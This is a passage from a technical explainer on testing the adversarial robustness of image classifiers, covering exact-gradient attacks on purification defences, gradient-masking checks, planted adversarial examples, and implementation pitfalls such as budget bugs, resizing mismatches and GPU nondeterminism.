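*DiffAttack* (2023) also reported a drop in accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%, close to the figures from Lee and Kim and from Li and colleagues. But when Du and colleagues reran this attack and averaged 50 fresh draws for each saved image, accuracy was 61.57%, which makes the agreement less reassuring. They warn against counting an attack as successful at the classifier's first wrong answer, which may be due to chance.

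### Exact gradients through 1,500 steps

MEFA, a framework Du and colleagues published in May 2026, uses gradient checkpointing to compute exact gradients with less memory. On the forward pass, the program saves only the image and the random noise at each purification step and discards the network's internal results. On the backward pass, it reloads the last saved image, recomputes that step, multiplies the gradient by the step's slopes, and then does the same for the step before.

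With checkpointing, GPU memory use stays constant however long the chain is, but the computation takes about twice as long. In a demonstration on one image, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps of an energy-based purifier, while checkpointing handled all 1,500. Where the two methods could be compared, their gradients agreed to within about one part in a million.

Liu et al. and Li et al. had already used checkpointing on diffusion purifiers in 2024. Du et al. applied it to the much longer energy-based defence. They also separated the attack from the scoring, so they could rescore saved images without repeating days of computation.

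Their results for 510 CIFAR-10 images, at a budget of 8/255 and averaged over 50 draws, show how much BPDA had missed:

| Purifier | No attack | BPDA | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| DDPM | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based, smooth | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

With exact gradients, AutoAttack's version of PGD gave nearly the same accuracies of 42.75%, 35.29% and 6.08%. On 100 ImageNet images at a budget of 4/255, the framework reduced accuracy to 22% with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with 40.93% and 44.39% in DiffPure's own tests.

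The adjoint method was also slower than exact gradients, taking 23 minutes per image instead of 18. On a small sample, it lowered accuracy only from 93.33% to 91.67%. The shorter chain took about four minutes and left accuracy at 50.59%, so it is a reasonable attack to try first.

The energy-based defence also shows that a network whose kinks are harmless can still produce a transform that misleads the attack. Each purification step moves the image along the gradient of an energy network, so the attacker has to differentiate that gradient. The original network used Leaky ReLU, which has a constant slope on either side of zero, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation treats each step as the identity. The "exact" gradient is then the same as BPDA's, and it misses the jumps in the energy gradient that occur when the image crosses a kink.

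Du and colleagues therefore trained a new energy network with a smooth activation function. They compare its 6.08% with the 54.90% originally reported for the defence, but those figures come from different networks. It is fairer to compare the 49.80% and 6.08% in the table. The original network may be just as weak, but an attack using exact gradients can't establish that.

### When a small gradient means real protection

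A transform that lowers the contrast of an image makes the gradient smaller without misleading the attack. If it replaces each pixel value x with 0.4 + 0.2x, a change of 8/255 becomes 1.6/255, and the gradient also falls to a fifth of its size. PGD still finds the right direction, but moving in that direction has less effect on the model. When the defender multiplied the logits by 40, however, the gradient disappeared even though every perturbation had the same effect on the model's decision as before.

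Lowering the contrast would be a poor defence in practice because it also brings different images closer together, and a classifier retrained on the result could learn to undo this by multiplying the differences by five. A good purifier would pull slightly altered copies of the same image together while keeping different images apart.

Liu and Wei measured how strongly diffusion purifiers do this. With the noise r fixed, they define the compression rate as

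$$\text{CR} = \frac{\|t_r(x + \eta) - t_r(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

and average it over random perturbations η of the same scale as the attack budget. A rate of 0.2 means that purification leaves a fifth of the difference between two nearby images. It doesn't mean that the purified image is close to the original. In their CIFAR-10 tests, DDPM increased the average ℓ2 distance from the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64.

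Researchers varied the number of noise steps in the purifier and attacked each version with fixed random seeds, so that changing noise could not mislead the attack. Reverse-only purification denoises the image without adding noise first. Each table cell gives the compression rate, followed by accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

| Purifier | 10 noise steps | 20 noise steps | 50 noise steps | 100 noise steps | 150 noise steps |
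|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.552, 0.1% | 0.420, 1.0% | 0.299, 8.6% | 0.231, 23.7% | 0.201, 35.3% |
| Reverse-only | 0.461, 0.6% | 0.355, 3.5% | 0.248, 18.5% | 0.195, 34.9% | 0.177, 43.0% |
| DDIM | 0.641, 0.1% | 0.499, 0.4% | 0.364, 2.2% | 0.281, 10.9% | 0.241, 15.6% |

Stronger compression goes with higher accuracy for all three methods. Methods with similar compression also have similar accuracy, such as DDPM at 0.201 and reverse-only at 0.195. This suggests that compression matters, not just the number of steps.

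The rates also suggest that vanishing gradients were not the main obstacle to testing these purifiers. A rate of 0.231 after 100 steps is an average shrinkage of about 1.5% per step, so the gradient through the purifier should be roughly a quarter of its original size, which is no problem for PGD.

Accuracy rises steeply once the compression rate falls below about 0.3, and Liu and Wei trace this to the classifier. Without a purifier, each image has a smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. If purification shrinks the attacker's change to a fifth of its size, the attack should succeed only on images whose smallest perturbation is below a fifth of the budget. For most images, the sizes of these smallest perturbations follow a bell curve, so the share of images that survive the attack rises along an S-shaped curve as compression gets stronger.

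The explanation can be used to predict accuracy without computing a gradient through the purifier. Using thresholds measured around the purified images, Liu and Wei predicted 26.0% accuracy for DDPM with 100 noise steps and measured 23.7%. They predicted 10.6% for DDIM and measured 10.9%, and they predicted 40.9% for reverse-only purification and measured 34.9%.

Predictions may be too high partly because the compression rate is averaged over random directions, while an attacker can choose the direction. According to Liu and Wei's own analysis, purification mainly removes changes that don't look like natural variation between images and largely preserves those that do. An attacker who concentrates on the preserved changes therefore loses less of the perturbation than average.

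The predictions look less reliable on ImageNet. Liu and Wei predict that a continuous diffusion purifier will keep 38.0% accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise. Du and colleagues attacked the same type of purifier without knowing the noise and reduced accuracy to 24%. The prediction therefore appears to be at least 14 points too high, although the test used only 100 images and the settings may have differed.

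*DiffBreak* goes further and rejects the idea that diffusion purification is robust. It argues that gradient-based attacks in effect target the diffusion model and steer its output towards adversarial images. It attributes the apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each image only once, and finds that the defence collapses once the attacker can resubmit an image. This doesn't rule out that compression gives some protection against a single attempt.

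## How can a tester tell that the attack, not the defence, has failed?

An attack has failed if it misses adversarial examples that a simpler method finds or that the tester planted. Several checks can reveal such misses. None can prove that an attack is strong enough, but a failed check is good evidence that the measured robust accuracy is too high. Most of these checks are easier to run and interpret if the defence is deterministic.

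### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a masked gradient, because a gradient-based attack that worked properly should not produce them.

An iterative attack should fool at least as many images as a one-step attack. If it fools fewer, it has probably got stuck. Randomness in the transform makes this comparison less reliable, because the two attacks face different random draws and a small difference between them may be chance.

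**Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** An attacker who knows the model can also run any attack that doesn't use this knowledge, so if a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack has failed. The published results for thermometer encoding already showed this. Images made on a different, adversarially trained model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the proposers' white-box attack left it at 80%. Randomness can hide this sign by making attacks that rely on the model's scores less reliable. It interferes less with transfer attacks, which prepare their images on another model. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a failed one is weak evidence that the defence works.

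**The attack has failed if an unlimited budget doesn't give it 100% success.** With no limit, an attacker can turn any image into a picture of something else. Even an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, lets the attacker turn every image the same plain grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy should fall to 10% or less. The check still works well on randomised defences, because a clear picture of another class should fool the model on nearly every random draw.

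**Random search finds adversarial examples that the attack missed.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget. A randomised defence can fail this check by chance, because so many runs are likely to include an unlucky draw. When Tramèr and colleagues tried a few thousand random perturbations per image on a randomised classifier of handwritten digits, its accuracy fell below 50%, mainly because its scores varied so much between runs. A tester can guard against this by rerunning each image with fresh random draws.

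**A larger budget doesn't help.** A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the success rate should rise with the budget. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, AutoAttack's version of PGD did not become steadily stronger against one of the ballot classifiers as the budget grew. If the defence is random, chance can create or hide small dips in the success rate.

*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), which tests quantum attention models, claims robustness only for results that pass four checks. PGD must succeed with a very large budget and reach a higher loss than a random change. A gradient-free attack must not reach a higher loss than PGD, and the loss must not fall as the budget grows. All 50 results passed, but they could hardly fail the last check, because the test carried the best perturbation from each smaller budget forward to the larger ones. When PGD ran separately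 at each budget, the loss rose steadily in only 35 of 40 distinct cases.

### Plotting the loss

Plotting the loss near an image can show why PGD fails. The tester moves the image in small steps along one or two directions and records the loss at each point.

Tramèr and colleagues examined k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each network layer (one in ten in the version they attacked) and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept. They measured the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest as the image moved in a random direction. Within a change of 0.1% to the input, the gap stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new value, then stayed constant again. The gradient is accurate between two jumps but contains no information about how the gap changes beyond them.

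The attack's progress also suggested this problem. Over 400 steps of ordinary PGD, the loss fluctuated widely and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the gradient by averaging it over random noise, the attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0%, compared with the 13.1% its proposers had reported. It reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%, compared with a reported 50.0%.

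Because k-winners-take-all is deterministic, the jumps in its loss plot must come from the defence. A random defence uses a new draw for each point, so its plot can look jagged even if the loss is smooth for each individual draw. To avoid this, the tester can fix the seed for the whole plot or average many draws at each point.

A smooth plot is weaker evidence than a jagged one because it covers at most two of an image's thousands of dimensions. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) similarly concludes that records of PGD's path, such as how the loss changes and how many steps the model withstands, help to describe an attack but can mislead when read alone.

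### Searching a small slice completely

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, far too many for a grid search. Lucas and colleagues instead choose one to six perpendicular directions and search only the images that those directions span. They divide each direction into evenly spaced points and test every combination that stays within the budget. With one direction they use 1,001 points. With six they use nine points per direction, for up to 531,441 combinations.

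The tester then runs PGD and a random search of the same number of points in the same slice. If the grid search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradient is probably misleading the attack.

The grid search needs a deterministic defence, because it tries so many points that a random defence can get some wrong by chance. Fixing the random numbers removes this problem, but the search then tests the defence only with those numbers.

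The table shows the results for k-winners-take-all at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Each figure is a share of the images for which at least one method found an adversarial example.

| Search method | Undefended model | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, one start | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, ten starts | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, twenty starts | 100% | 91% |

On the undefended model, PGD with one start missed 8% of the vulnerable images, so a few misses are normal, but against k-winners-take-all it missed 37%. Extra starts recovered most of these, but this does not show that twenty starts are enough.

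With twenty starts, PGD found 96% of the vulnerable images in one-dimensional slices but only 83% in six-dimensional ones, where the grid search found them all. On the undefended model, PGD found every vulnerable image at every slice size. Extra starts probably help even less in the full 3,072-dimensional space.

The check is informative only if the slice contains adversarial examples. If no method finds any, the tester learns nothing about the gradient.

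### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, avoid this difficulty by changing the model so that an adversarial example must exist. For each test image, they:

1. create slightly altered copies well inside the budget, and at least one copy exactly at its limit;
2. keep the defence and the network up to the last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the inner copies from those at the limit;
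3. skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly;
4. run the original attack on the modified model, starting from the unaltered image.

The new layer puts the copies at the limit in a different class from the original image, so they are now adversarial examples. If an attack finds none, the attack has failed, because the tester knows they exist. The input transform stays in place, so an attack with a poor gradient through it should have the same trouble as before. The researchers also rescale the new layer's logits to the range of the old ones, so that the test preserves any problem with loss saturation.

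Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to find at least 95% of the planted examples. The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences fell below this. One of these attacks found only 4%. The code had left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. Correcting this and increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 100%. The corrected attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

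The test must be hard enough that weak attacks fail it. Zimmermann and colleagues measure its difficulty with a random search that tries about as many points as the attack does. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong. Training the new layer on more inner copies makes the test harder, and planting more adversarial examples makes it easier. They recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that the random search still does much worse than the attack.

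Two faulty evaluations passed the test. For one defence, the random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. For the other, the attack tried to move the model away from its own prediction instead of away from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the modified model always classifies the unaltered image correctly.

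A low score doesn't prove that the defence works or that the attack is useless. Four attacks that broke defences still scored below 95%, which suggests that stronger attacks may exist.

With a fixed transform, a planted example stays adversarial. A random transform weakens this guarantee because the features that reach the new layer change with each draw, so the model may recognise the example on one run and not on the next.

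In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) give a few training images wrong labels to find a model's weakest points. After training the model, they look for small changes to those images that restore the correct answer. With one adversarially trained model, the attack succeeded on 91.10% of the images whose wrong labels the model had learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of normal images. This method can't measure how many adversarial examples an attack misses, because a suitable change isn't guaranteed to exist within the budget.

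### Two sources of masking in one defence

The defence in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) shows why a tester may need several of these checks. It makes copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them all to one network. Separate classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores.

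The defence seemed to pass one of the warning-sign checks. When an attack with no budget limit started from a plain grey image and aimed for a particular class, it produced a recognisable picture of that class, as often happens with robust models. The gradient therefore worked for large changes.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the gradient worked badly for small changes. They plotted the loss in a plane with one direction towards an adversarial example and the other at right angles to it, and the surface was full of spikes. Using the same random numbers at every point made it much smoother, but it still had a clear local minimum. Averaging over random draws gave a fairly stable surface with small spikes.

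Noise can't explain a local minimum that remains when the noise is fixed, so something deterministic could also be obstructing the attack. Zhang and colleagues don't say what caused the minimum, but they used their attacks to identify CrossMax as a second source of masking. The original attack also found only 60% of the planted adversarial examples in Zimmermann and colleagues' test.

CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. For each class, it then subtracts the highest of the resulting scores across the layers and, in the released code, keeps the third-highest result. The final score for a class therefore depends on at most two layers at a time, and which layers these are can change with the ranking. This probably contributes to the masking, because the gradient leaves out most of the layers that could affect the ranking after a larger change.

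Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average during the attack, which made the model easier to fool. That result could have meant that CrossMax provided real protection, so they tested the resulting images on the original defence, including CrossMax. Many still fooled it, so the direct attack had failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

The table shows accuracy after each change to the attack, with a budget of 8/255. The figures are averages over ten runs on 100 test images.

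| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| CrossMax replaced during the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Steps, draws and loss tuned | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21 points, while adding EOT lowered it by only five more. Some of the tuned attack's further gain may also come from averaging over the randomness, since it used up to 100 draws per step. A tester who only averaged over the noise would still have been attacking through CrossMax.

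### When the attack breaks the rules

The first version of this evaluation reported near-zero accuracy, partly because of a bug. The attack ran PGD in several rounds, and each round kept the image within 8/255 of the previous round's output instead of within 8/255 of the original image.

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports that he could not reproduce the results with his own code, which tracked the size of the perturbation, so he examined the attackers' code and found the error. The perturbation reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. One image had changed by 83/255, more than ten times the budget, and twenty rounds could have allowed a change of 160/255.

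None of the five warning signs would have revealed this bug, because they indicate attacks that are too weak. An attack that exceeds its budget would also find planted examples more easily.

For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues used two separate programs. One runs the attack and saves the finished images. The other loads them and scores them against the original defence and data. Such a scoring program can check the budget directly by confirming that

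$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where x comes from the original dataset and x′ is the saved image. It should not take x from the attack program, which might already have altered it. Separate scoring also prevents a tester from accidentally counting successes against a modified model, such as the version without CrossMax.

The correction raised the measured accuracy to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, still far below the original claims. Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger, 54-layer version of the defence. He also argues that some successful attacks within the budget change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience an altered picture of a house and a short list of classes, most people chose "road", as the model had. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were recognisable in this way.

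### A defence from September 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called oscillatory predictive learning. Its network represents features as small rotating vectors that pull their neighbours into alignment, which may stop a local disturbance from growing. The network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another before it learns the classes. The vectors start in random directions, so the defence is random even though it doesn't transform the input.

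The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square, which uses only the model's scores | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack's random mode, 20 draws per step | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps and five draws per step | 76.10% |
| Transfer of images made on a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Some of these results suggest that the attack is working properly. AutoAttack's random mode reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.31%, so the attack works on a standard network. Increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy from 79.80% to 76.10%, and most of that drop came before step 50. Habibi and colleagues also note that Square was less effective than AutoAttack, as expected if the gradient is informative. That comparison is weaker evidence than it would be for a deterministic model, because the random starting directions add noise to the scores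 that Square compares.

The transfer result is a warning sign that the PGD attack may have failed. Images made on a different kind of network lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, while PGD with full access to the model lowered it by only 10.7. That gap is much larger than the variation of 0.76 points between separately trained models. Habibi and colleagues' own tests therefore put robust accuracy at no more than 70.59%, below the headline 76.63%, and they acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce it further.

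They don't report a one-step attack, a random search within the budget, an attack with a very large budget, a loss plot, a grid search or a test with planted examples. Their test of attack strength varies the number of steps but not the size of the permitted change. They measured accuracy under random noise, but an average over noisy images doesn't show whether a search could find a damaging change for each image.

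A version of the model without randomness could make many of these checks easier. It scored 76.81% under attack and 85.25% on unaltered images, so the defence's measured robustness doesn't seem to depend on randomness. A tester could run a grid search on this version and plot its loss without averaging over random draws. They could also use the standard version of AutoAttack, which includes Square and two other attacks that the random mode leaves out or replaces.

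The main model uses two-dimensional vectors. With four-dimensional vectors, accuracy on unaltered images rose to 92.06%, but accuracy under attack fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional vectors are too tightly coupled for an attacker to move them independently. It is also possible that only the two-dimensional model masks its gradient.

A tester could check this the way Zhang and colleagues checked CrossMax, by making adversarial images on the four-dimensional model and scoring them on the two-dimensional one. If these images fooled the two-dimensional model much more often than PGD does, at least part of its measured robustness would be due to masking. If they rarely fooled it, the tester would learn less, because the two models may be too different for the attack to transfer.

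## How should a test with fixed transforms be set up, and what does it leave out?

A tester should fix the transform's settings, run a separate attack through the transform for each setting, and score the saved images on the deployed software. The result applies to an attacker who knows the settings, not to one who faces unknown or changing conditions, such as a camera that may photograph an object from any angle.

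### Setting up the test

Suppose a classifier blurs and crops every image before labelling it. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. List every operation between the image file and the model's answer, including decoding, resizing and normalisation, and note which software performs it.
2. Choose a grid of fixed settings. Four blur widths and three crop sizes make 12 settings. One of them should leave the image unchanged, because its accuracy has to match the undefended model's.
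3. Rebuild each transform from operations that the neural network library can differentiate, and compare its output with the deployed software's on ordinary images.
4. Check that the pipeline gives the same output twice and that its gradient is correct.
5. Attack each setting separately. The gradient should pass through the transform, and the budget should limit the change to the image before the transform, since that is the image the attacker controls.
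6. Save the finished images, then score every saved set at every setting with a separate program that runs the deployed software.

The last step produces a table with a row for each setting attacked and a column for each setting scored. The main results are on the diagonal, where the images are scored at the setting they were made for. The other cells show how often images made for one setting fool the model at another, which can reveal a failed attack. If images made for a light blur fool the model behind a heavy blur more often than images made for the heavy blur do, the attack on the heavy blur missed adversarial examples. To get a tighter upper bound on accuracy under attack, the tester can count an image as correct at a setting only if none of its saved versions fools the model there.

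Attacking 12 settings on 1,000 images, with 100 steps per image, takes 1.2 million gradient computations. An EOT attack on a random version of the same defence, with 20 draws per step, would take 2 million.

Small samples can hide differences between settings. In a quick-start example for RobustBench, Croce and colleagues attack a CIFAR-10 model on 50 images and measure 52% robust accuracy. The same model is listed on the leaderboard at 59.53%, after a stronger attack on many more images. The standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 images and about 1.5 with 1,000. Using the same images at every setting also makes differences easier to detect, because each comparison then includes the same easy and hard images.

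The attack's step size has to suit the budget. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, its ten-step attack succeeded 64.8% of the time with steps of 0.01 but 40.1% of the time with steps of 0.05, which is larger than the whole budget.

Attack code can also apply the perturbation limit at the wrong scale. Many ImageNet models divide pixel values by about 0.225 before the first layer. If the code applies the 8/255 limit after this division, the attacker can change the original pixels by only 1.8/255, and the model will look more robust than it is.

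### Checking the output and the gradient

The tester can check repeatability by running the same images through the pipeline twice. Differences around the seventh digit usually come from floating-point rounding. Larger ones suggest a random transform or a layer left in training mode. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons during training, so a model with it still on gives a different answer each time.

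Batch normalisation needs a separate check. If its layers are left in training mode, they rescale each image's features using the other images in the batch. Running the same batch twice still gives the same output, so a repeat run doesn't detect the mistake, but running one image alone and then within a batch does. In one of the evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues corrected, normalisation layers left in training mode helped make a broken defence look robust.

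For the gradient, a finite-difference check can test all the pixels at once. The tester picks a random direction v and a small step h, and compares the two sides of

$$\frac{L(x + hv) - L(x - hv)}{2h} \approx v^{\top} \nabla_x L$$

where L(x) is the loss of the whole pipeline, including the transform. A handful of random directions will almost certainly expose a transform that the backward pass leaves out. The check works best in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic a loss near 1 is accurate to only about 10⁻⁷, so with h = 10⁻⁶ the error in the measured slope could reach 0.1.

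Rounding passes this check when h is tiny, so it helps to repeat the comparison with h as large as one attack step. Some pixels then cross a rounding threshold, and the measured slope no longer matches the computed one.

### Gradients that stop at the image library

Pillow and OpenCV, two common image libraries, work on plain arrays of numbers and don't record their operations for backpropagation. If the attack code converts an image to such an array, blurs it and converts it back, backpropagation stops at the blurred image.

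Ideally the program then reports an error. Some attack code instead takes the gradient at the blurred image and applies it to the original, so the tester is unknowingly using the identity in place of the blur when calculating the gradient. That weakens the attack when an exact gradient exists, as Sitawarin and colleagues found with the differentiable version of BaRT.

Rebuilding the transform in differentiable code solves this problem but can introduce another, because the new code may not match the old.

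### Different resizing code

Two programs can both offer "bilinear" resizing but give different results. Suppose each shrinks a row of four pixels to one. Plain bilinear sampling averages only the middle two pixels. A version with anti-aliasing, which prevents jagged patterns, averages over a wider area. We'll assume here that it weights all four pixels equally.

An attack through the plain version gets a gradient of zero for the outer pixels and changes only the middle two. If it brightens both by 0.03, the plain version's output rises by 0.03, but the anti-aliased version's rises by only 0.015. A tester who attacks one version and scores the other could mistake this smaller change for robustness.

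Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, measured mismatches of this kind on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. They used the same face-recognition model throughout and varied only the preprocessing. The model scores the similarity of two photographs from −1 to 1, and the attacker tries to lower the score between a photograph and others of the same person.

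Changing the resizing method had little effect in most cases. The LowKey attack, computed through area averaging, reached a similarity of −0.59 when the system also used area averaging and −0.48 when it used nearest-pixel sampling. But Croft and colleagues applied anti-aliasing where relevant, so their results don't cover a mismatch between plain and anti-aliased bilinear resizing.

One combination, the MIM attack with nearest-pixel sampling, failed badly. Its images had a similarity of 0.99 under every other resizing method, so the attack had almost no effect there. Nearest-pixel sampling gives a gradient of zero to every pixel it skips, so MIM probably changed only scattered pixels, which the other methods then averaged with unchanged neighbours. LowKey also optimises a blurred copy of the image, which spreads the gradient to nearby pixels, and it didn't have this problem. But this explanation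 is incomplete, because MIM's images did poorly even under nearest-pixel sampling, with a similarity of 0.87.

Preprocessing errors can also change a ranking. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues found that RobustBench had been resizing and cropping ImageNet test images that were already the right size. The error affected the leaderboard for ordinary image corruption, such as fog and noise, and correcting it swapped the top two models.

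### Saving images with 256 levels

An attack works with fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving the image can change each value by up to half a level. That is at most a sixteenth of a budget of 8/255. Many pixels don't change at all, because PGD tends to push them to the edge of the permitted range, which is a whole number if the original image and the budget both use whole levels.

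Eddoubi and colleagues tested nine detectors on adversarial images saved both as exact numbers and as PNG files, at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Saving as PNG changed the attack's success rate by at most 0.5 percentage points.

Rounding can matter more when the budget is smaller. At 1/255, it can move a pixel by half a level, which is half the budget, and a change of 0.4 levels disappears. Some code cuts off the fraction instead of rounding, which can darken a pixel by almost a full level. If the budget isn't a whole number of levels, rounding can push a change over the limit. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, and a change of 7.65 rounds to 8.

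The tester should save the exact values for diagnosis and, if the deployed system accepts files, score the 8-bit files. Saving them as JPEGs would add another transform to the test.

### Sums in a different order

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs, the chips that run most neural networks, split long sums among parallel threads, and for some operations the order varies from run to run. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, warn that this variation can prevent robustness from being assessed accurately.

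A later study by the same group, *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025), measured the effect on graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. The researchers trained 100 models and counted correct answers on 500 inputs. They compared deterministic operations with ordinary ones, whose order can vary. They also ran a second job on the same GPU, choosing one that would disturb the order of the sums, and searched for the most damaging order.

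| Attack | Deterministic | Ordinary | Disturbed by a second job | Worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| PGD, strength 0.01 | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| Attack towards the decision boundary, strength 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

Ordinary variation made no difference to the average, so it matters little here to a tester who isn't facing a deliberate disturbance. The abstract gives the largest drop from the second job as 4.6%, for the attack in the last row. The counts for that attack fall from 316 to 303, or 2.6 percentage points of the 500 inputs. Graph networks are more exposed than most image classifiers because their standard software adds up each item's neighbours in no fixed order.

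Differences this small matter only for inputs very close to the decision boundary, which an attack tends to produce when it stops at the first wrong answer. If the tester lets the attack continue until the wrong class leads by a clear margin, the saved images are more likely to be misclassified on another machine too.

The attack and the scoring may also run on different kinds of GPU. A single GPU typically repeats its results, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but different GPU designs may add numbers in different orders. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that settings that force deterministic operations work only within one design. Models trained on different designs can make very different predictions even when their accuracy is similar, so the tester should copy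 the trained weights to the second machine instead of retraining there.

### Attacking with and without the transform

*ARB4WM*, a June 2026 benchmark for simulated robots, compares attacks that ignore a defence with attacks that account for it. In both cases, Zhang and colleagues apply the defence before the robot's controller receives the image. The attacks differ only in whether they compute their loss on the raw image or the defended one.

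They measure how much of the lost performance the defence restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{defended score} - \text{attacked score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{attacked score}}$$

If a robot scores 900 normally, 300 under attack and 600 under attack with the defence, the recovery is 0.5. A negative recovery means the robot did worse with the defence than without it. The adaptive gap is the recovery against attacks that ignore the defence minus the recovery against attacks that account for it.

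Zhang and colleagues tested three defences on eight tasks: JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood. JPEG and the median filter had the highest recovery when the attack ignored them. They also had larger gaps than noise, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to an attacker being able to model structured, deterministic transforms.

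Noise had a small gap because it gave little protection to begin with, and its recovery was sometimes negative. The gap alone is therefore a poor measure of a defence, so a tester should report both recoveries.

The attack may also have been weaker against noise. The multi-step version starts from the original image and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so if the gradient signs changed between steps, part of the budget would go unused.

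Recovery also depended on the task. It was highest when a robot arm had to slide a plate and lowest when a cart had to balance a pole. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the plate stays recognisable after filtering, while compression and smoothing blur the thin pole that the controller has to track.

### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench still has its three original entry rules: a classifier must have non-zero gradients, be deterministic and contain no optimisation loops. A classifier with a fixed blur meets all three. Fixed JPEG compression breaks the gradient rule, random crops break the determinism rule, and Defense-GAN's search breaks the rule against optimisation loops.

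Croce and colleagues explain that defences outside these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without improving robustness much. They exempt defences with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing, from this criticism. Deterministic models with provable guarantees can enter the leaderboard, but it has no separate ranking for randomised defences, so researchers who propose one have to arrange their own adaptive tests.

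Meeting the rules doesn't guarantee an accurate score. SODEF, the differential-equation defence whose adjoint gradients misled attackers, is on the RobustBench leaderboard with 64.20% robust accuracy. MeanSparse's score fell two points when someone attacked it with BPDA. The leaderboard therefore shows the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack result and flags potentially unreliable results. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

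### A perturbation fitted to one crop

An attack on one fixed setting can exploit details that other settings don't share. Croft and colleagues measured this by keeping the recognition model the same and changing the face detector, which finds the face in a photograph and sets the crop. Each detector cropped a little differently. The table gives LowKey's success rate for five of the seven detectors they tried.

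| Detector used in the attack | Scored with MTCNN | Scored with OpenCV | Scored with Dlib | Scored with CenterFace | Scored with RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 83% | 48% |
| CenterFace | 58% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 53% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 64% | 95% | 93% | 100% |

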